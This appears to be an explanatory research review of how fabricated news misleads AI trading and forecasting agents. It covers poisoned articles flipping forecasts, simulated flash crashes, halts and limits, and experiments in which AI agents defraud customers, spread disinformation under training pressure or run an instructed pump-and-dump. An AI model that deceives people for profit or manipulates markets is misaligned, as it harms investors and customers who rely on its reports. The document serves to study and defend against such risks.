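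The false reports made the agent put about 80% of its buying power into trades that somebody else had chosen, and its largest temporary losses grew. The same trades would have lost money in a falling market, so the $1,309 should not reassure the customer. Changes in decisions are therefore better evidence of manipulation than changes in returns, at least over periods as short as these.

### False articles and small forecasting models

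Forecasting systems use news to predict events, and people bet or make plans based on the predictions. A typical system searches an archive for articles about a question, gives the most relevant ones to a language model, and asks it for a probability. Anyone whose article enters the archive may be able to influence that probability.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested how false news affects three AI forecasters that used small open models, which anyone can download and run. The test used 500 questions with known answers from ForecastBench, a public question set for comparing AI forecasters, and an archive of 17.4 million news articles.

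The researchers added false articles that supported one answer to each question. They counted a forecast as flipped if it crossed 50% to the side the articles supported, and excluded forecasts that were already on that side. In the forecaster they studied most closely, one article flipped 56% of the eligible forecasts, five flipped about 70%, and ten flipped 89%. In the other two forecasters, five articles flipped a slightly larger share.

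Some forecasts would have flipped anyway. When the researchers ran the same forecaster twice without false articles, 12% of forecasts flipped by chance. Adding five balanced articles on the same topic flipped 17% to 32%, depending on the forecaster and the direction. After subtracting these flips, five false articles flipped another 41 to 54 of every 100 forecasts.

No equivalent test used one balanced article, so the 56% flip rate includes some flips that any new article on the topic would have caused. A move from 49% to 51% also counts as a complete success. A single false article moved the average forecast by 13 percentage points, which is enough to matter to a gambler but smaller than a reader might expect from the flip rate.

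Some individual forecasts moved much further. One was about whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. The forecaster initially gave this a 15% chance, then a 95% chance after five false articles. Tether did not become insolvent that year.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The forecast probability is p, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Tether forecast scored 0.02 before the false articles and 0.90 after them. For the most accurate of the three forecasters, articles written to oppose its original forecasts worsened its average score from 0.18 to 0.37.

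The forecasters were not accurate even without false articles. Only 15% of the questions had the answer "yes", and giving a 15% chance every time would have scored 0.13. The researchers also gave two of the forecasters false articles that always supported "no". These slightly improved the average score because "no" was usually right, so a misled system can appear more accurate by luck, just as it can earn higher trading returns by luck.

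The publisher's name made no difference. Lu and Zhang labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure websites or the most common outlets in the archive, and the average forecast moved by about 21 percentage points in each case. The trading agent responded strongly to signs of credibility, but those signs were in the text itself, whereas the forecasting model worked from bullet-point summaries that may have left out the publisher's name.

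Telling a model to be sceptical did not help either. One forecaster had instructions to distrust speculative and single-source reports, but five false articles flipped its forecasts slightly more often than they flipped those of the same model without the instructions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the sceptical version also kept fewer articles. On average, 3.7 of the five articles it kept were false, compared with 4.1 of the up to ten that the other version kept.

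### One false article and newer models

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) repeated the test with five more capable models from five companies. It used 183 questions about share prices and 308 from prediction markets and ForecastBench about sports, politics and economic data. It separated what a model does after reading a false article from how often a forecasting system finds the article.

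To study the effect of reading it, they put one false article at the top of a set of five. Their main measure was:

reversal rate = forecasts that moved to the article's side / forecasts that had opposed it

On the share-price questions, the article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts by the three models that ran every test. On the other questions, it reversed 74% on average across four models. The table shows the results for each model.

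| Model | Reversed share-price forecasts | Reversed forecasts on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 97% | 74% |

Many share-price forecasts were close to zero, so tiny changes could reverse them. When Zhang and Stadie repeated the forecasts without showing the false article, 17% of those that had opposed the article reversed anyway. But small forecasts don't explain the main result. On 83 questions where a model's opposing forecast was large enough to act on, one false article still reversed 76% of the forecasts.

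The 82% is probably a little too high for another reason. The researchers kept a false article about a share price only if it had already moved a different model in the intended direction. They did not apply this rule to the other questions, so the 74% is the safer figure.

Zhang and Stadie also included a control that Wang and Saxena's October study lacked, putting a genuine news article in the same position as the false one. The genuine article changed 22% of decisions on share prices, and the false article changed 64%. On the other questions, the figures were 17% and 52%.

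The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from the invented claim. They are right that simply adding a document doesn't explain it, but the false articles reported dramatic events chosen to affect the exact question, while the genuine ones were ordinary recent news. The models apparently respond to important news whether or not it is true, so a genuine article about an equally dramatic event might have changed just as many forecasts.

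### Finding the article

A false article has no effect if the system never reads it. A simple system that searched the archive once for each share-price question found the article in 17% of runs. Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from their published descriptions. One was the AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, and the other was a system from xAI, the company that makes Grok. Both search many times for each question and found the article in about 90% of runs.

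In one run, the rebuilt xAI system forecast Disney's share price over five days by averaging eight separate forecasts. The average was a rise of 1.4% without a false article, and a fall of 2.4% after the system's own search found a false report about a large fine.

Finding the article did not always change the answer, because it was one of about 22 passages that each part of the system read. When the two systems searched for themselves, they reversed 22% to 74% of opposing forecasts, depending on the topic. The simple system reversed 16% to 33%, but much of that was chance. On share prices, it reversed about 20% of its opposing forecasts even when it had not found the article.

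The 90% rate may overstate the risk on the open web. The researchers' archives contained only about 3,000 to 4,500 passages each, and an article written for one exact question stands out more in a small archive. They did not test live systems because that would have meant publishing false financial news. Still, the rate was high because a system that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find planted articles, and that should also be true elsewhere.

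### Doubt that did not change the forecast

The models flagged nearly all the false articles, but they also flagged too many genuine ones. When Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated, the models classified 98% of the false articles and 46% of the genuine ones as fabricated. If one article in every 100 were false, a system that used these answers to filter articles would reject about 46 of them, 45 of them genuine.

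The models did much better when the researchers told them that exactly one of five passages was false, picking the right one 94% of the time. This suggests that they can rank passages by how suspicious they look but can't judge how suspicious a passage must look before they should call it false. In practice, nobody can tell a forecasting system how many of its articles are fake.

The models rarely raised such doubts while forecasting. In the simple system, they relied on the invented event in 95% of their written explanations and questioned it in only 6%. The instructions said that the evidence might be unreliable and should be weighed critically, but they also told the models never to refuse to give a number. The models therefore could not reply, as Luna often did, that they needed confirmation.

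A model could still have expressed doubt by forecasting a very small change. To see whether it would, Zhang and Stadie gave models two false articles that supported opposite forecasts. The contradictory articles made the models more decisive, reducing the share of forecasts too small to act on from 68% without false articles to 31% on the same questions.

The direction of these forecasts was hard to predict. On one question about the chip maker Texas Instruments, a model forecast a rise of 4.0% when the favourable false article came first and a fall of 6.5% when the unfavourable one came first. Without either article, it forecast a rise of 0.6%. Most explanations mentioned the conflict between the articles, but none of the 614 that the researchers examined expressed uncertainty about the direction.

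This partly answers Wang and Saxena's open question about contradictory reports. With a second report, the share of forecasts that followed the original false article fell from 86% to 44%, so a second report can stop an author from controlling the forecast. It did not make the models wait for better evidence. The second report was also false, so the test does not show how the models would treat a company's genuine denial.

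With false articles, forecasts of share prices mostly matched the article author's guess, but average accuracy did not reveal this. The forecasts pointed in the right direction 48% of the time without false articles and 52% with them. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article's direction turned out to be wrong, and rose from 46% to 86% when it turned out to be right.

Zhang and Stadie warn that accuracy is therefore no longer a useful measure of this harm. That is true for these questions, but only because the original forecasts were no better than a coin toss. A system that was usually right would become visibly less accurate if someone else's guesses replaced its own. The false articles had less influence on longer-term forecasts. On a separate set of ForecastBench questions about shares, one article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54% of opposing 30-day forecasts.

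### What the tests show about the strongest models

None of these studies tested the most capable models available in December 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Zhang and Stadie, who found that four models from different companies all had reversal rates between 73% and 77% on questions other than share prices. If models resisted false news better as they became more capable, these rates would probably differ more.

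Progress against prompt injection does not seem to have made models better at resisting false news. By July 2026, Anthropic's best model resisted nearly all injected instructions. But in a separate test, one false article reversed 75% of the share-price forecasts that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, had made in the opposite direction. The two tests measure different things, and Anthropic's best model might have done better than Sonnet on the forecasts.

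Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 changed 45% of its trading decisions, gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases after the fake headline, and GPT-5.6 reversed 87% of its opposing share-price forecasts. These figures don't show that newer models are easier to fool, because the tests differed. Wang and Saxena labelled the false text for GPT-5 but not for gpt-5.6-luna, and a forecast can change direction more easily than a trading decision because a forecaster can't choose to do nothing.

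Being able to do nothing probably matters a great deal. Luna chose not to act on two of the four old hoaxes and explained why. That option disappears when a system must always produce a number, or when a customer tells an agent to act on all news immediately.

Greater intelligence should help most when a false report contradicts something the agent can check. GPT-4o rejected false market indicators for this reason. A stronger model with more tools could check more, for example by searching the live web, reading the company's filings or noticing that local news sites had not mentioned a fire. The single-decision tests by Wang and Saxena did not let the models do any of this or decide again later. They show how a model responds to an unconfirmed report when it has to act at once, but not how well a stronger agent would do if it could investigate first.

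## From misled agents to a falling market

One AI agent selling 80 Halbrook shares does not move the price. Whether false news can move a price through such agents depends on how many of them hold the shares, how many make the same mistake, and how quickly their orders arrive.

When agents make unrelated mistakes, their orders largely cancel out. If a hundred agents each misjudged Halbrook independently, and each was as likely to buy 80 shares as to sell them, there would typically be about ten more orders on one side than on the other, a surplus of about 800 shares. The buyers waiting at $50 could absorb that many. But when all hundred agents believe the same false post, they sell 8,000 shares and the price falls to $47 or lower.

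### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Agents have correlated errors when they tend to be wrong on the same occasions and in the same direction. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Take N agents whose individual errors have variance σ², with the same correlation ρ between every pair. The variance of their average error is:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

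With ρ at 0, this is σ²/N, so a large group has a very small average error. With ρ at 1, it stays at σ² however many agents join. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that ten copies of a small Llama model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Solving 10/(1 + 9ρ) = 1.4 gives a correlation ρ of about 0.68. The researchers measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.70 in their main tests.

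Adding more copies barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 here. It stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the researchers increased the number of agents from five to 40. Mixing models helped somewhat. The average correlation between models from four different families was 0.40, so ten such forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Training appears to cause part of the problem. Developers often fine-tune a model to favour answers that people or other models prefer. In one pair of otherwise similar models, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80.

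These figures come from small models that chose between a true answer and a common misconception. Such questions may exaggerate ρ, because a popular misconception is likely to mislead every copy. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes more generally that any measure of excess agreement depends on what counts as independence and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

Spiro (2026) reports a higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for people. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters with unrelated opinions would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors if they always stayed close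 to 50%. The 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason, and the comparison with people is fair only if both figures use the same definition.

The exact value matters less when a trade follows a fake headline. The DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time they saw the false report of an investigation. When agents all sell on the same report, they act like one very large seller, even if they disagree about other things.

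### Two hundred agents at live prices

Agents may also make similar trades without any false report. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents $100,000 each in pretend money and let them trade at live prices for seven days in October 2026. The agents ran on four model families. Some could read each other's messages or notes, and others worked alone.

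All 50 agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in TSM, a semiconductor company, 46 of them on the first day. Five that worked alone bought at the same price in the same second. They could not have copied each other, but they shared the same model, instructions and tools, and any of these could explain the match.

Most of their other holdings differed. Pairs of isolated Opus agents had an average of 18% of their money in the same investments, excluding a fund that tracks the whole market. The figure was 14% for isolated DeepSeek agents and 8% for isolated Grok agents. Communication raised it to between 30% and 40% for DeepSeek agents, and to between 20% and 44% for Grok agents that shared a message board.

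These agents were therefore far from acting like one giant trader on ordinary days. But the experiment included no fake headline, and pretend orders can't move a real price. Testing whether a false report can make agents crash a market requires a simulation in which their orders move the price.

### A simulated market

Wang and Saxena built one in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*. It has a single share that is always worth $100, and it runs for one hour in steps of one second. Each second, the price follows this rule:

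new price = old price + λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random change

λ is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004, so selling 1,000 more shares than other traders buy lowers the price by 40 cents. It can rise to five times that level when the price has moved a lot in the last minute, which imitates the way market makers withdraw from a nervous market.

Value traders pull the price back towards $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above.

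Each AI agent starts with 300 shares, worth $30,000. It makes a decision every 240 seconds, because a popular design with several AI roles took at least that long when the researchers timed it. The agents' decisions are staggered. They buy, sell or hold as often as the real models did in the single-decision tests, and an agent that sells puts all its shares in one order.

A large sale without any AI agents shows how the rule works. The seller sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. At first the value traders buy fewer than that, so the price falls. It stops falling when they buy 200 a second, which happens at a discount of 200/80, or $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by an average of 2.6%. The small random changes probably account for the difference, because the researchers recorded the lowest point of each run.

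The same arithmetic works for a larger shock. Selling 220,000 shares in five minutes is 733 a second, which implies a discount of $9.17. The simulated fall was 9.2%, about the size of the crash of May 2010.

### Why the agents' sales cut deeper

The arithmetic doesn't predict the market's behavior when the agents sell. The fake headline reaches 14 out of every 15 agents, and those running on the DeepSeek model all sell within one 240-second cycle. The table compares the fall implied by their average rate of selling with how often the market had a flash crash, which the researchers define as a fall of at least 5%.

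| DeepSeek agents | Average shares sold per second | Fall implied by that average | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 150 | 175 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 200 | 233 | 2.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 350 | 4.4% | 100% |
| 400 | 467 | 5.8% | 100% |

At a steady rate, it would take about 340 agents to push the price down 5%. In the simulation, 200 were nearly always enough. With 400 agents, the price's lowest point averaged 9.6% below value instead of 5.8%. The other two models gave similar results.

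The difference arises because each agent sells 300 shares at once. The large seller sells 200 shares every second, and the value traders can keep pace once the price is low enough. In a calm market, an agent's order lowers the price by 12 cents. When λ is at its highest, the same order lowers it by 60 cents, so four agents selling in the same second can lower the price by $2.40 before the value traders respond. These jumps make the market less calm, which keeps λ high for the next sale. The value traders soon push the price back up, but a run counts as a crash if the price is 5% down even briefly.

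Two variations support this explanation. With 200 agents, no run crashed when λ stayed constant or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. With 400 agents, every run still crashed in both variations, because the average rate of selling was then high enough to cause a crash by itself.

In one typical run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes after the headline, dropped to about $91 as the orders arrived, and recovered within minutes. With 400 agents, the agents' owners ended up 5.2% worse off on average than if they had held their shares, or about $1,560 on a holding of $30,000.

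The value traders profited by buying those shares at low prices. Wang and Saxena point out that someone who sold short before posting the headline would also profit. The simulation includes no short seller, so it doesn't measure the size of that profit. Buying back a large short position would push the price up and reduce the profit.

Some agents can also make a fall worse without reading headlines. The DeepSeek model often sold after the price dropped and its position was losing money. In a simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, with no false news, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna, which ignored price changes, made no difference. A false report that misleads one group of agents could therefore cause another group to sell, as in the cascade that Franklin and colleagues describe.

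The researchers also checked whether their table of measured decisions was a fair substitute for a live model. They had Luna make each agent's decisions separately during the ten minutes after the headline, using the prices the agents themselves had moved. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, the same as before.

### Halts and limits

Wang and Saxena then tested several ways to stop the agents. A fast halt blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. Ordinary code triggers the halt, so it doesn't have to wait for a language model's output. Hard limits cap each agent's position at 300 shares and stop the agent from trading once it has lost 3%.

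They also simulated Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks. In their version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the last five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The table gives the average deepest fall below $100 with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Large sale, no false news | 2010-sized crash, no false news |
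|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 headline runs, which used 200 or 400 agents and all three models. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price. If a price slides evenly from $100 to $93 in four minutes, its five-minute average is still about $97.20. The lower limit is 5% below that, about $92.30, so $93 is within the permitted range despite the 7% fall.

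The limit restrained the price a little, even without a pause. In the 2010-sized crash, the price fell faster and trading paused about twice per run, but the agents still made the crash worse.

Hard limits worked less well against the headline than against the other shocks. With hard limits alone, 6% of headline runs still crashed. An agent can sell on a false report before it has lost anything, so a loss limit doesn't stop the first sales. The fast halt did better because the first few sales triggered it, and it blocked the orders other agents were about to send.

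The halt can also stop trading unnecessarily. During a calm hour, the agents' own trading triggered it an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Real prices jump more often than prices in the simulation, which change by small random amounts, so a real halt would probably need an even less sensitive trigger.

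A halt could also trap an investor in a share whose true value has fallen. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who had held on. With both controls, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. Stopping the agents therefore helped their owners even when the bad news was true. But the value fell only once in this test. If a share kept falling for weeks, an agent that had reached its loss limit could not sell until somebody intervened.

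### When a stop-loss makes things worse

Many investors would expect a loss limit to work like a stop-loss, which sells the shares, rather than to stop the agent from trading. When the simulated agents sold automatically after losing 3%, the share price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 runs.

If all 400 agents bought at $100, their stop-losses all trigger at $97. The broker sends the orders immediately, without the 240-second cycle that would otherwise spread them out. Under the price rule, selling 120,000 shares in one second at the calm value of λ lowers the price by $48, and the drop is larger in a nervous market. If the agents bought at different prices, the first sales push the price down to the next agent's trigger, and that agent's sales push it down further towards the next.

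The fast halt did not help, because the stop-loss orders came from the broker's system, which bypassed the halt. In the simulation of a 2010-sized crash, the market collapsed in all 150 runs even with the halt on. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, also lists simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible way for similar agents to make prices more volatile.

The simulation probably exaggerates the collapse, because λ doesn't depend on order size and no new buyers arrive when a $100 share falls to $50. A stop-loss may be sensible for one investor whose sale barely affects the price, but it becomes dangerous when many accounts set similar triggers on the same thinly traded stock.

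Wang and Saxena conclude that a hard limit should halt an agent without selling its shares. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes a halt that works without the language model. Seven have published code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These gaps are less alarming because none of the published code can send orders to a broker. If someone connects it to a broker with market access, American rules require that broker to block orders that exceed preset limits.

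Regulators had a reason to insist on such limits well before AI agents existed. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Nobody had fed the software false information, but no control outside it stopped the orders, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, are more pessimistic about controls that act during a crisis. Both work at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, but write in a personal capacity. They argue mathematically that a model shared by many agents creates a risk that adding more agents can't dilute. They think monitoring can't remove this risk either, so regulators should limit how much the financial system depends on any one model.

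Nagaraj and Lee's result about monitoring concerns irreversible actions that no review can intercept. The simulated halts seem to contradict it, since they removed nearly all of the damage while every agent still used the same model. But a broker can hold an order before it reaches the exchange, so a halt is closer to prevention than to monitoring. Their argument is stronger for trades that have already gone through.

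### How many agents a real crash would need

The simulated share is thinly traded, so selling about $12 million of it over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which would be a large drop for a famous company's shares. Wang and Saxena repeated the headline test in markets two, five and ten times as deep, and the number of agents needed for a crash rose in proportion. In the market that was five times as deep, 1,500 agents crashed the price every time.

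They note that 1,500 is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. That figure makes a crash sound easier than it would be, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, while the average account had about $1,700 in total in October. Together, the 1,500 agents hold $45 million, or 18% of the roughly $250 million in all of Robinhood's agent accounts that month.

Smaller accounts also sell in smaller amounts, so the steady-rate calculation gives a better estimate of their effect. In the original thin market, a 5% fall would take about 6,000 accounts of average size, each fully invested in this stock. Today's agents at Robinhood could hardly cause such a fall in a well-known stock. A more realistic target would be a much smaller stock that had become popular with the agents' owners.

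The simulated agents are also unusually alike, and the result for 200 agents depends heavily on this. The crash rate fell from about 92% to 4% when the researchers gave the agents five different investing styles, because the value investors and long-term savers among them tended to hold. It fell to zero when the headline reached only half the agents or when the number of value traders was doubled. Mixing the three models made no difference, because all three usually sold on this headline.

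With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run under all of these changes. Most of the crashes stopped only when each agent had its own decision cycle, between one and ten minutes long. In that version, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, and it took 600 to crash it nearly every time. Real agents run on different schedules, so this version is probably the most realistic, but an alert that woke all the agents at once would bring the crashes back.

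The simulation also assumes that value traders never doubt that the share is worth $100 and never run out of money, which makes the market too stable. Real buyers who saw the headline might leave, as half the buyers did in the Halbrook example.

### AI traders that improve prices

The simulation gives the job of correcting the price to value traders who aren't AI agents. AI agents can do that job too. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which the true value of a share jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They mixed AI agents with noise traders, who buy and sell at random, and measured the average gap between price and value:

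tracking error = average of |price − value|

The error fell steadily as AI agents replaced noise traders. In a market of only AI agents, it was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar result from a type of experiment in which human traders often produce bubbles. Prices set by AI agents mostly stayed near the true value, and the agents' final portfolios were more alike than people's.

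The improvement in Ross and colleagues' market is unsurprising, because the AI agents received an estimate of the share's true value and the noise traders did not. When the price is below that estimate, the agents all buy, so their similarity helps by bringing the price back up quickly.

The same similarity did harm when the researchers added false commentary. In every round, each agent read eight comments claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. When AI agents made up the whole market, the tracking error rose to five to seven times its level with noise traders alone. Only 42% to 68% of the agents' orders pushed the price towards its true value, compared with all of them under neutral commentary.

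This was a harsher test than a single fake headline. The false claims never stopped and no comment contradicted them, whereas a company's denial would have ended the Halbrook story after ten minutes. The claims also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate.

Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models traded more alike, even after they removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and value. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds generally, using several leading models would offer less protection than it seems to. But the evidence is thin, because the 21 pairs in the analysis came from only seven models, and the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

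The two simulations are compatible. Wang and Saxena's agents saw a price and a headline but had no estimate of what the share was worth, so they had little reason to think $91 was cheap. An agent that had valued the company from its accounts might have bought at that price, and enough such agents would have stopped the fall. But these agents would need to trust their own valuation more than the news, which would be a mistake if the factory really had burned down.

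## AI agents as the source of the false report

In the experiments on trading and forecasting agents, the researchers supplied the false news. An AI agent could also invent an event, publish a report of it and trade on the reaction. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of an agent doing this for profit, whether in shares, cryptocurrency or prediction markets.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. An agent's post can look exactly like a person's, and outsiders can rarely match a post to a trade. Even in the Myrnohrad bet on Polymarket, where anyone could see the suspicious edit and the payouts, nobody has publicly shown who owned the winning accounts.

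A case would also be hard to recognise. Suppose investigators learn that a language model wrote the false post about Halbrook's factory. A person may have asked the model for a hoax, which makes the person the fabricator and the model a writing tool. An agent may have repeated a lie it found elsewhere. Or the model may have hallucinated, making up the fire by mistake. The agent deceived people for gain only if it published a false story because it expected to earn money from the reaction. Wang and Saxena use the phrase "agents as attackers" for a different case, in which an outsider has misled or taken over the agents.

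### Invented news and token campaigns

An AI system has already published made-up news on a site where people bet on real events. CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes an analysis that found many errors in the AI-generated news timelines on Polymarket's website, including references to news stories that never existed. These errors look like hallucinations. There is no sign that the system placed bets or chose its errors to move a price, but a gambler who believed one could still have lost money.

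People also still write their own hoaxes. A 21-year-old man published fake polls before the American midterm elections, and some observers suspected he was trying to manipulate prediction markets. He called it a social experiment and denied seeking a profit, according to Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026).

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is probably the best place to look for agents that manipulate on their own. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) analysed 137,485 of its posts and found groups of coordinated accounts promoting the creation of a crypto token called CLAW, which the paper calls the clearest case of financial manipulation on the platform. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classified over 3,000 of 228,684 posts as malicious, including financial scams and attempts to steal passwords and hijack other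 agents.

*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found that token transactions made up 62.8% of all posts, and that the agents making them were mostly not the ones holding conversations. Repeating a minting command thousands of times may make a token look popular, but it doesn't report a false event. Posts about cryptocurrency also received much lower scores from other users than other posts did. People configure the agents on Moltbook and can post there themselves, so observers can't tell from a scam on the site whether the idea came from a model or its owner.

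### A program that learned to slant its posts

The closest experiment is in Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025). Byrd put a trading program on a simulated exchange that replayed real orders for eight American companies and one fund. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, in this case the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

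About every 30 seconds the program chose how many shares to buy or sell and set a tone on a numerical scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small Llama language model then wrote a social media post about the share in that tone. A second trading program read a sample of recent posts about once a minute and traded in the direction of their overall tone.

Nobody told the first program to mislead anyone, and it had no information about what its two numbers did. The first program averaged a profit of about $803 per run when its posts reached the second program, and $533 when it only traded. Profit rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the program learned to influence the other trader through its posts.

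That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Profits varied by thousands of dollars from run to run, so luck could explain part of the difference. The second program's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20, so most of the extra $270 came from elsewhere. This doesn't rule out manipulation, because the second program's orders could have moved the price at which the first one traded with others. But the feed also contained at least a hundred other posts a minute, compared with about two from the program.

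Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of trading used to train the program. In an earlier test without a second trader, the program's average profit was only about $20 on a later half hour not used in training.

The program controlled only the tone of the posts, so it never invented an event. The language model did make things up, including a sale of 10,000 shares in one post, but the program had no way to request that claim. The experiment therefore suggests that a reward for profit can teach a program to slant what it publishes. It does not show that such a reward can teach a program to invent an event, such as a factory fire.

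### Language models that deceive for gain

Language models can choose to cheat when it is profitable. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents as buyers and sellers of services where only the seller knows what the customer needs, as in car repair. Over repeated rounds, the sellers got away with widespread fraud because the buyers focused mostly on price. The sellers became more honest when the researchers made them consider others' interests. The sellers profited by deceiving their own customers, but they published nothing.

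Training can push a model to make false public statements. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to be truthful. These are relative increases, so a large percentage can reflect a small initial number of false posts. The models also had no money to trade with.

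In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) had ten agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 trade on a simulated crypto exchange for 72 rounds in each of eight runs. The agents could also send messages and launch their own tokens. In one run that the researchers reconstructed in detail, agents launched a token, praised it in public, drew in followers and then tried to sell. This is a pump and dump, in which someone makes false or exaggerated claims about an asset they own so that they can sell it at a higher price.

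The researchers had assigned these roles, telling one agent to plan the launch and the exit, another to promote the token, and others to trust confident messages. The agents chose only the wording, the timing and the individual orders. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test whether a model would think of the scheme by itself. It does show that a current model will carry out such a scheme when instructed to, at least in a simulation.

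In half the runs, a safeguard checked each financial request and could block it. It did not check messages, so an agent could keep promoting a token after the safeguard had blocked one of its trades.

### Manipulation without a false word

An algorithm can also mislead other traders through its trades. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, examines how well-informed AI traders could manipulate investors who follow price trends. Knowledge at Wharton publicised the research in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

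Their traders are reinforcement-learning algorithms, not language models. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, explains that each algorithm keeps a table with the profit it expects from every action in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry, roughly as follows:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest experience

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight new experience gets. The version in this research can also plan, which means it anticipates how a trade now will change the situation later.

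Suppose true good news raises the value of a Halbrook share from $50 to $52. The algorithms estimate this new value correctly and buy together, which pushes the price to $53. Trend followers then buy because the price is rising, which takes it to $56. The algorithms sell to them as the price rises. It then drops back to $52, and the trend followers lose money.

Such a plan should be hard to keep to. Once the price is far above value, each algorithm gains by selling before the others. If the bubble never grows large, the others have no good way to punish an algorithm that abandons the plan. According to the abstract of *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), when trend following was strong, the algorithms overcame both obstacles by learning rules that depend on price levels, without sending each other any messages.

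Simpler algorithms that only react to past results did not learn this scheme. But a companion study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that they did learn to collude. Each traded less aggressively than it would have in real competition, so all of them earned more. In very noisy markets, this happened because a few bad experiences had taught them to avoid aggressive trades. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity", and it had the same effect on the market as a strategy would.

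Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets because the algorithms can't distinguish an experiment from real trading. That is true when their input is a table of numbers, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one. For example, real trend followers might change their approach after losing money several times.

This research is good evidence that manipulation can arise without anyone planning it. It provides little evidence about fabricated events, because the news in it is true and only the price is misleading. A trading agent told to follow price trends, like the one in Wang and Saxena's October study, could lose money because of misleading prices without reading any text.

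### What deployed agents already have

An agent would need four things to profit from its own false report.

| Requirement | Whether deployed agents have it |
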